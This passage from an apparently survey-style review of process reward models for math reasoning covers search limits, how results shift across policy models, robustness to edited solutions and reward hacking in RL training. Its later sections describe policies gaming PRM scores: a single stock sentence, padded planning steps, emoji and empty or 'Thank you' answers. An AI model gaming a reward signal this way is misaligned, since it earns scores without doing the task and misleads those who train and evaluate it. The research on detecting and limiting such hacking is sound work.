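In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a stronger PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model. The table gives average accuracy on 23 problem sets and the total text generated.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
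| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not statistically significantly different from best-of-8, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as much text. Greedy best-first search reached a finished solution only 53% of the time, presumably because it kept returning to high-scored early steps.

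The MCTS average depends heavily on one benchmark, MMLU STEM, where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. The gap is large enough to suggest a technical problem. Without that benchmark, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, so MCTS may be about as accurate as best-of-8, though it uses far more compute.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the results to the PRM being less reliable early in a solution. Near the end, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the final answer was right, compared with about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Greedy and beam search use the early scores to prune partial solutions, whereas this version of MCTS uses only the scores of finished solutions.

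Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect PRM, because the outcome is less certain early in a solution. The lower correlation is therefore weak evidence that the PRM judges early steps badly. But a search still has to discard partial solutions early, when the scores are least informative about the answer.

The rule for combining step scores mattered too. Over whole solutions, the minimum had the highest overall correlation with correctness (0.58), followed by the last score (0.56), the mean (0.55), the product (0.53) and the maximum (0.21). The sum had almost no correlation (0.02), probably because it rewards solutions for having more steps. Best-of-8 selection scored 72.2% with the minimum and 72.7% with the last score, a difference that is not significant.

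### What delays the decline

The clearest measurement of a delay comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). They trained a value model that outputs a range of plausible values for each partial solution, which should be wide for solutions unlike the training data. To select candidates, the search draws a random value from each candidate's range and keeps the candidate with the highest draw, repeating this until it has enough different candidates. An unfamiliar candidate with a low average score therefore has some chance of surviving. The table gives coverage on GSM8K, with Mistral 7B as the policy model.

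| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

By 8 solutions, ordinary search no longer outperformed sampling. The new method was still ahead of sampling at 8 and roughly level with it at 16, so it about doubled the number of solutions at which search kept up. With a single solution, the new method did worse than ordinary search. The test also used a value model trained on final answers instead of a PRM, and search again generated much more text than sampling.

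Song, Ma and colleagues apply a similar idea to PRMs by rerunning the model with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much the score varies. In their MATH example, the wrong step scored 0.09 higher than the correct one, but this lead was well within the variation in the wrong step's score, which had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the correct step. Their search method uses extra computation to recheck promising but uncertain candidates, and they report higher accuracy than other search methods at several budgets.

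They also prove that the loss from wrong picks can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, instead of in proportion to it. This requires running the PRM more times at later steps and assumes that its scores are right on average, because averaging would not fix a mistake that the PRM makes on every run.

Better PRMs improve search, but a higher average does not show that the decline starts at a larger budget. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports an average gain of 5.6% over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in beam search. Agrawal and colleagues trained PRISM, a PRM, to score a correct step above a wrong one in the same position. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. If those rates applied to whole solutions, with no false negatives and $p = 0.2$, the ceiling would rise from 0.27 to 0.35. Agrawal and colleagues report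 gains of up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in best-of-n.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes changing what the search rewards. Ordinary beam search can keep a step that lowers the chance of reaching a correct answer, because that chance was high before the step. In this invented example, the search keeps two of three candidates.

| Candidate | Chance of success before the step | After the step | Change |
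|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Ranking by the chance of success keeps A and B, two continuations of the same partial solution. Adding credit for progress can also keep C, which takes a different approach. But progress is measured by the change in score, which combines the errors of two estimates and can reward a lucky guess.

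Beam search can rely less on step scores by estimating the value of a partial solution from continuations sampled from the policy model. A reward model then scores only the complete responses. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims a provable advantage over best-of-n for this kind of beam search, but the result does not cover searches that prune on a PRM's scores.

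The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before accuracy declines. *Whether or Where?* describes a procedure that estimates how accuracy changes with the number of samples, checks the estimate, and returns a sample limit. In the example with 1% top-scored errors, a limit of eight would keep accuracy at 91% instead of letting it fall to 37% at 100 samples, but it could not raise accuracy further.

A rule for when to stop sampling needs evidence from outside the PRM. Cinquin and colleagues tested a search that stopped sampling next steps once another draw was unlikely to raise the PRM's score enough to justify the extra compute. Its best average accuracy was 71.4%, no better than majority voting, because a higher score did not reliably indicate a better step.

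Snell and colleagues instead chose the search method and its settings by problem difficulty. With a budget of 16, this nearly matched best-of-64. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions per problem and did not count that computation in the comparison. A search limit or method chosen using one policy model's solutions may also be wrong for another's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

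## How results depend on the model that wrote the solutions

A PRM's results can change when a different policy model solves the same problems. A stronger policy produces fewer wrong solutions for the PRM to filter out, which shrinks the PRM's gain even if it judges solutions as well as before. The PRM can also judge less accurately if the new policy writes in an unfamiliar style or makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

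### Fewer errors to remove

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the user picks an accepted solution at random.

| Policy's own accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 26 | 38% |
| 60% | 82% | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 64% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. It accepts right solutions three times as often as wrong ones, so by the precision formula in the previous section, it always triples the odds of a right answer. As the policy improves, the verifier seems to get worse when measured in points gained, but better when measured by the share of errors removed.

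Reasoning models leave very little room for a verifier to improve scores on older benchmarks. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-R1 at 97.3% on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. The verifier above would raise that to 99.1%, a gain of about nine problems.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a policy's errors are spread across problems, which affects how much a verifier can help. The verifier raises accuracy from 60% to 82% if the policy solves each problem 60% of the time, but no verifier can raise it if the policy always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

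Liu, Gao and colleagues measured how much PRMs improved policies of many sizes on the same 500 problems. For each policy, they used the selection or search strategy that suited it best. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much the odds of a right answer increased.

| Policy (Qwen2.5) | Single attempt | With a PRM | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 7.0 |
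| 1.5B | 54.4% | 85.6% | 31.2 | 5.0 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| 32B | 82.4% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 72B | 83.8% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 2.2 |

The last column falls by more than two thirds, though it should stay roughly constant if only the policy's starting accuracy mattered. The larger models may make more of their errors on problems they never solve, or their errors may be harder to detect. Either explanation would fit these figures.

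### Solutions unlike the training data

A step's Monte Carlo label depends on which model completes the solution. A PRM trained on a weak completer's labels may therefore reject good steps from a stronger policy. If the completer is stronger than the policy, the PRM may steer the policy toward approaches it can't carry out.

Labels for correctness avoid this problem, but a PRM can still pick up traits of the models that wrote its training solutions, such as step length. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B have the same base model but were trained on solutions from different models. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that, with the same policy and budget, a search guided by the Deepseek version generated nearly twice as many tokens. The Deepseek version's training solutions were also longer, averaging 333 tokens compared with 237, and their steps averaged 58 tokens compared with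 47. In one example, the Mistral version gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a wrong answer. Two PRMs are too few to prove that the training data caused these differences, but it is a likely cause because the base model is the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, conclude that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, and had each choose among responses in its own subject. They then compared responses by measuring which weights of a reference model each one activated. The similarity between mathematics and code responses was 30.95 for chosen responses and 26.75 for unselected ones. These figures don't show whether the chosen responses resembled the training data. The PRMs may simply have chosen a larger share of correct responses, which could be more alike than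 wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues ran a more direct test, using a Qwen policy as the familiar one and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the unfamiliar one. They built PRISM from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and compared the two on best-of-n, using weighted voting to pick the answer. PRISM gave better results than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with both policies, and the improvement was larger with Llama. They interpret this as evidence that PRISM generalizes better to new kinds of solutions. But the test used only 100 MATH problems, and the two policies may also differ in accuracy. Liu, Gao and colleagues report that the Llama model solves only 41.4% of MATH problems in a single attempt, which leaves a lot of room for any better verifier to improve its results.

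### Subtler errors from stronger models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of harder-to-spot errors from that of policy accuracy. It used 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, both to write and to check solutions. The 12 benchmarks had 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and each verifier judged eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible.

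The researchers measured how often verifiers accepted correct solutions and how often they rejected wrong ones. To compare policies on wrong solutions, they used only problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per policy. This kept a strong policy's higher accuracy from directly affecting the result.

Verifiers accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they missed far more of the wrong solutions written by stronger models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. If both models were right 90% of the time and the verifier accepted 95% of their correct solutions, 96% of the accepted Llama-3.1-8B solutions would be correct, compared with 91% for Qwen3-32B.

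In a language model's review of almost 99,000 wrong solutions, the solutions written by stronger models had fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

Other factors may have contributed to the drop from 68% to 17%. The verifier and the stronger policy are both Qwen models and may share blind spots, although nearly all verifiers showed a decline. Mistakes in the answer keys could also exaggerate the drop, because a strong policy is more likely to give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

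Verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but their ability to catch incorrect ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

Solutions from strong policies remained hard to verify even with a stronger verifier. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B brought similar, limited gains on solutions from the strongest policies. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger policies.

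Weaker models gained more from having their solutions checked. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, and filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Some of that narrowing would happen even if both models' errors were equally easy to spot. For example, a verifier that triples the odds that a solution is correct would raise accuracies of 60% and 70% to 82% and 87.5%.

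All the verifiers in this study were prompted models judging whole solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about PRMs. The low Hard2Verify scores described earlier fit the same pattern, since GPT-5 and other strong models wrote those proofs, but the problems were also harder, which may have lowered the scores.

### Whether the ranking changes

Changing the policy can change the ranking of PRMs as well as the size of their gains. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared eight reward models on six policies' solutions to 500 MATH problems. The table shows best-of-n accuracy for six of the reward models, averaged over values of n from 8 to 128. The last policy is an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

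| Reward model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 43.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| PRM, human step labels | 57.2 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 46.0 |
| CRM, which models the first error | 58.2 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 52.1 |
| PRM, partly pseudo-labels | 43.6 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 59.9 |
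| Final-answer labels only | 60.5 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 60.6 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 61.0 |
| The study's own PRM | 61.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 63.3 |

Four different reward models come first or tie for first with at least one policy. Many of these changes in ranking could be due to chance. If one PRM is right and the other is wrong on one problem in twenty, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the leaders are usually closer than that.

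Some reversals in ranking are far too large to be due to chance. The PRM trained on human step labels beats the one trained partly on pseudo-labels by 13.6 points with Llama 3, but loses to it by 13.9 points with the DeepSeek model. With the DeepSeek model, the PRM trained on human step labels also does worse than taking a single solution. CRM is within 3 points of the best with the first five policies but 11 points behind with the sixth.

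The human labels came from PRM800K, where annotation usually stops at the first error. PRMs trained on them may therefore have learned little about solutions that contain an error and then a correction, as reasoning models' solutions often do. Another possible explanation is that a length limit cut off many of the DeepSeek model's solutions. Its single-attempt accuracy of 51.6% is surprisingly low, since Liu, Gao and colleagues report 92.4% for an older, 7-billion-parameter model of the same kind. If many solutions were cut off, the last column partly measures how well each PRM avoids unfinished solutions.

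Code results were more stable, though they cover only two PRMs. Chen and colleagues tested their mathematics and code PRMs with three policies on four programming benchmarks. The mathematics PRM had the higher average with all three. Its lead over majority voting fell from 4.7 points with a 7B coding model to 2.4 with a 32B one and 1.1 with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. On one benchmark, neither PRM improved on a single attempt by QwQ.

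The best way to use a PRM also changes with the policy. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n, beam search and a beam search variant that splits the search into independent parts to keep the candidates varied. With policies below 7 billion parameters, best-of-n did better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. With 72-billion-parameter policies, best-of-n did best at every difficulty level. They suggest that strong models can reason through the steps without a verifier to choose each one.

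Search usually worked better than best-of-n with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, and worse with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, search using the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs could do worse than majority voting. Skywork-PRM-7B and the Qwen PRMs also did well with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the large difference between PRMs held for both policies.

Which aggregation rule works best can also depend on the model that wrote the solutions, as it did when Zhang and colleagues switched to a 72-billion-parameter policy in the best-of-8 tests described earlier.

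### Drift while the policy is training

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training, which can make a fixed PRM less accurate. Suppose the PRM catches 80 of 100 wrong solutions. If training eliminates 60 of those 80 and none of the 20 that the PRM misses, 20 of each remain, and the PRM's detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. The policy may also learn new mistakes that the PRM scores highly, which would lower the rate further.

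Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of decline with PRIME, the training method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. A fixed PRM lost accuracy as the policy changed, but one that they kept updating did not. PRIME uses an implicit PRM, so the updates need only final-answer labels for the policy's new solutions. This makes frequent updates practical, but it doesn't guarantee that the PRM will still detect wrong steps in solutions with correct answers.

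*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* shows how much the choice of a fixed PRM can matter. It trained Qwen3-4B with final-answer rewards and used PRM scores only when all eight sampled solutions to a problem were wrong. Without a PRM, training raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. With the PRM trained on human step labels, accuracy after training was 59.0%, slightly lower than before training. It was 63.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 65.4% with the study's own PRM. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the PRM trained on human labels became less accurate or was misleading from the start.

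### Testing with more than one kind of policy

ProcessBench F1 combines separate accuracies for flawed and error-free solutions, so it does not depend directly on how often a policy is right. It can still depend on the policies' writing styles and on how subtle their errors are. The headline score pools solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, so a reward model can score well overall and still do poorly on any one model's style.

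None of the twelve models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions is a reasoning model, so the benchmark can't show how a PRM handles long solutions in which the model backtracks and corrects itself. The long-trace benchmarks described earlier do include some solutions of this kind from early reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this either, because their Qwen3 policies wrote solutions without extended reasoning.

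A more robust test would have policies of different strengths and from different families solve the same problems. At least one should come from a family that contributed nothing to the PRM's training data, and at least one should be a current reasoning model. Researchers could extend Zhou and colleagues' design to PRMs by adding human labels for the first error, then report how often the PRM locates errors and how often it accepts error-free solutions for each policy. Splitting the same solutions into shorter or longer steps would show whether the scores depend on formatting.

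Tests of selection and search need several policies too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a 5.6% average gain in beam search with a single policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Reporting each policy's single-attempt and majority-voting accuracy would help readers tell a weaker PRM from a policy with less room to improve. For a PRM meant for reinforcement learning, the test should also include solutions from several points during training, with new step labels for each.

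## Whether plausible wording is rewarded in place of correct reasoning

A PRM learns from text, so it may learn what correct steps usually sound like instead of what makes them correct. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily show which it has learned, because wording and correctness vary together in the solutions. Researchers have therefore edited solutions to change one without the other, and have trained policies on PRM scores to see what raises those scores.

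Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, turn the suspicion into predictions that can fail. Let $R$ be the PRM's score for a whole solution, and let

$$\Delta R = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

If a PRM's scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, the change in reward after an edit, $\Delta R$, should be near 0 when the edit changes only the wording and far below 0 when the edit breaks the logic. When a policy trains on these scores, its scores should rise only if its accuracy also rises.

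### Edited solutions

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. An automated check confirmed that each edit worked as intended, and the researchers read the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using its lowest step score, and a 7B PRM from Skywork, using its last step score because that PRM estimates the chance of success. The last two columns give the average $\Delta R$.

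| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Compute the sum of" becomes "Add … together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | "Divide both sides by 4" becomes a long sentence about solving for x | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | "can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | "He got two more, so Josh now has 4" becomes "Josh now has 4, since he got two more" | −0.03 | −0.02 |
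| Swapped question | A solution about walking to work follows a question about a rope | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | The question now says 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted assumption | "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" appears in a remainder problem | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | The PRM receives only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

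The four edits to wording move the average score by at most 0.04, as the hypothesis requires. But GPT-4o writes fluently, so each edit replaces one fluent version with another. Making a correct solution clumsy would test more directly whether fluency raises the score, and none of the edits does this.

The PRMs detect some kinds of broken logic better than others. Changing the numbers in the question lowers the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 out of a possible 1, so it must have detected the mismatch in most cases. Swapping the whole question lowers the score by only 0.32, even though the solution then answers a different problem.

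The paper's text and its appendix table contradict each other on how well two PRMs detect swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes them, typically lowering its score by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses them. In the table, however, Qwen's average fall is larger than Skywork's. Skywork's score changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more.

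The results for inserted assumptions are also inconsistent. The table shows a large average fall for Qwen, but according to the text it catches some assumptions and misses many, and according to a figure caption it misses them. Both the table and the caption show that Qwen strongly penalizes changed numbers, so this is the safest of the results on broken logic.

Skywork's smaller drops in score are also harder to interpret. Its score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and an unnecessary assumption often leaves the answer unchanged, so a drop of 0.15 might be reasonable. The table doesn't give the original scores, which limit how far each score can fall. A solution that starts at 0.5 can't drop by 0.85.

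### A missing question and a wrong one

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made similar edits a year earlier and measured their effect on best-of-n as well as on scores. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when each reward model chose among eight solutions. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for the Skywork PRM and from a 1B Llama model for the other two.

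| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM, 7B | RLHFlow PRM, 8B | RLHFlow ORM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.7 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 65.8 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.3 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

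Removing the question lowers results by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Xu and colleagues call this a minor effect and conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent with itself, not whether it follows from the question. But the drop is between a quarter and two fifths of the gain from choosing with the question, which was 2.3 points in the Skywork test and 8.2 and 10.4 in the others.

A solution also tends to repeat the problem's numbers and goal, so a careful human reader could judge much of it without seeing the problem.

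Using the wrong question removes the entire gain for all three models, so they do not ignore the question. In a separate test with Skywork's 1.5B PRM, changing numbers in the question changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on grade-school problems. Deleting every step except the final answer also changed the scores a great deal, so they did not depend on the answer alone.

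These results fit a model that checks whether the pieces of text it is given agree with each other. This is less than verifying an argument but much more than judging style, because it can catch errors in well-written solutions, such as using 3 miles when the question says 8.

### Wrong steps that pass

Agrawal and colleagues compared how often verifiers accept correct steps and reject incorrect ones on PRMBench, a benchmark made by inserting errors into correct solutions. The last row shows PRISM, their retrained version of the Qwen PRM, and the last column shows the unweighted average of the two rates.

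| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% | 70.1% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe a general tendency to give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. GenPRM doesn't fit this description because it rejects nearly half of the correct steps. It has almost the same average as the Qwen PRM, so the two differ mainly in strictness.

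The 31% is also not the share of all errors that the Qwen PRM catches. In the same paper's ProcessBench results, this PRM locates the first error in 55% to 71% of flawed solutions, depending on the subset. PRMBench labels redundant steps and some true statements as wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the excess credit to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for PRMs, pushes a step's score toward the probability that the step is correct. Without evidence about a particular step, the best score is therefore the base rate, about 0.73, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The PRM should reject a step only when the evidence favors "wrong" by more than about 2.7 to 1.

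This account is plausible but incomplete. The Qwen PRM's developers trained it on their own filtered solutions, not on PRM800K, and Agrawal and colleagues don't report how skewed the labels in that data were.

To counter the imbalance, they trained PRISM on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial solution, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

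$$L = -\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$$

Here $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of the right and wrong steps, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the fraction problem, a pair could be the right step 5x = 6x − 14 and the wrong step 5x = 6x − 7. If they score 0.85 and 0.80, cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily for being far from 0, while the new loss only widens the gap between the two scores. The imbalance disappears because each pair has one right and one wrong step.

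PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from a solution and used them as wrong continuations of an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. For example, "x = 14" might come directly after the line that defines x. The statement is true but nothing yet supports it, so this training could help a PRM reject miracle steps, but it could also teach the PRM to reject legitimate shortcuts.

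With PRISM, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69% to 47%, but the share of right steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. PRISM's higher average in the table means that it separates right steps from wrong ones better and is not merely stricter. The extra data alone did little, since a PRM trained on it with the ordinary loss still accepted 67% of wrong steps. Using the new loss with 12,000 pairs and no extra data lowered this to 61%.

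The improvement does not carry over to ProcessBench F1. After the last reported training stage, the model locates 58.5% of first errors on OlympiadBench, up from 54.6%, but accepts only 72.6% of error-free solutions, down from 85.5%. Its F1 falls from 66.7 to 64.8.

### Training a policy on the scores

Training a policy on a PRM's scores is a harsher test than editing solutions, because the policy can change its solutions in any way that raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the solutions don't improve. Inputs optimized directly against a PRM can also raise its scores for flawed solutions, though PRMs differ widely in how vulnerable they are.

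Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0. That policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

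The Skywork policy still wrote full solutions. To find out how much of its higher score came from style, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score, Skywork 1.5B |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the PRM's score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions then lowered it by 0.169, or 43% of the gain. In the editing test, rewording lowered scores from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02 on average. The much larger drop here suggests that training had filled the solutions with phrasing the PRM scores highly, although the two tests used PRMs of different sizes. The remaining 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy barely changed.

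The experiment provides little evidence about how much a PRM could help a capable policy. The policy it trained solved only about one of the 30 AIME problems, an accuracy of 3% to 4%. A policy this weak produces almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce, so even a perfect PRM might not have raised its accuracy by much. The study also covers only two PRMs, but it shows that both can give near-perfect scores to a policy that solves almost no problems.

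### Padding and empty answers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had earlier found the opposite kind of shortcut. They trained another 1.5B policy on two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for each step. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the step reward. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored 0.98 and 0.97. Its later steps shrank to single words or an emoji. The policy ended up less accurate than one trained with only the final-answer reward.

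Whether a policy learns to pad or to stop early depends largely on how training combines the step scores. If the reward is their sum, every extra step with a positive score raises it. If the reward is the lowest score, an extra step can never raise it:

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n, r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

The safest solution is then a very short one, which explains why a single harmless sentence was enough for the Qwen PRM. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention that trained models exploit reward models by writing either many needless steps or very few steps.

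Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $w$ is the position of the lowest-scored step, the value of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

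The following invented solution starts with three planning steps and contains a mistake in a later step. Wrong steps receive negative scores in this example, as they do from the study's PRM.

| Step | Score | Value by sum | Value by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Outline an approach | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Name the formula | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, wrongly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

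Under the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt at a calculation less likely. A policy trained this way can learn to plan without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Under the minimum, training makes all four steps less likely.

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, but reward hacking began at step 270, when the policy started giving empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The PRM's score for the first line can't reflect the fact that nothing follows it.

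### What slows the hacking

Cheng and colleagues' most effective measure was to add some rewards for correct final answers. They trained on about 8,000 MATH problems and checked final answers on 800 of them. For the rest, the PRM was the only source of reward. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Final answers only | PRM and 10% answers |
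|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination scores highest for every policy. Its 5-point lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one small contest set, AMC23, and shrinks to about 0.6 points without it. The runs with a PRM needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. The paper gives an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM only, but the five scores average 48.3.

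Training can collapse even if some answers are checked. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the answer check, the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

Gao and colleagues tried to make padding worthless without giving up the sum. One of their methods subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at 0:

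$$r' = \min(r - \eta,\, 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, a step scored 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.20 receives −0.70, so extra steps can lower the total reward but never raise it. Their other method rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so most of the scores cancel in the total. They report that both methods consistently stabilized training for policies with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These runs also rewarded the policy for right answers, which worked against stopping early.

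The choice of PRM also matters, in ways that ordinary tests don't predict. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's minimum rule to compare their unsupervised PRM with one they trained on PRM800K's human labels. The two scored almost the same on best-of-8, at 60.1% and 60.0%. But when used as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised PRM led to hacking in fewer than 50 iterations, while the unsupervised one showed no sign of it by the end of training. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a policy trained on final answers.

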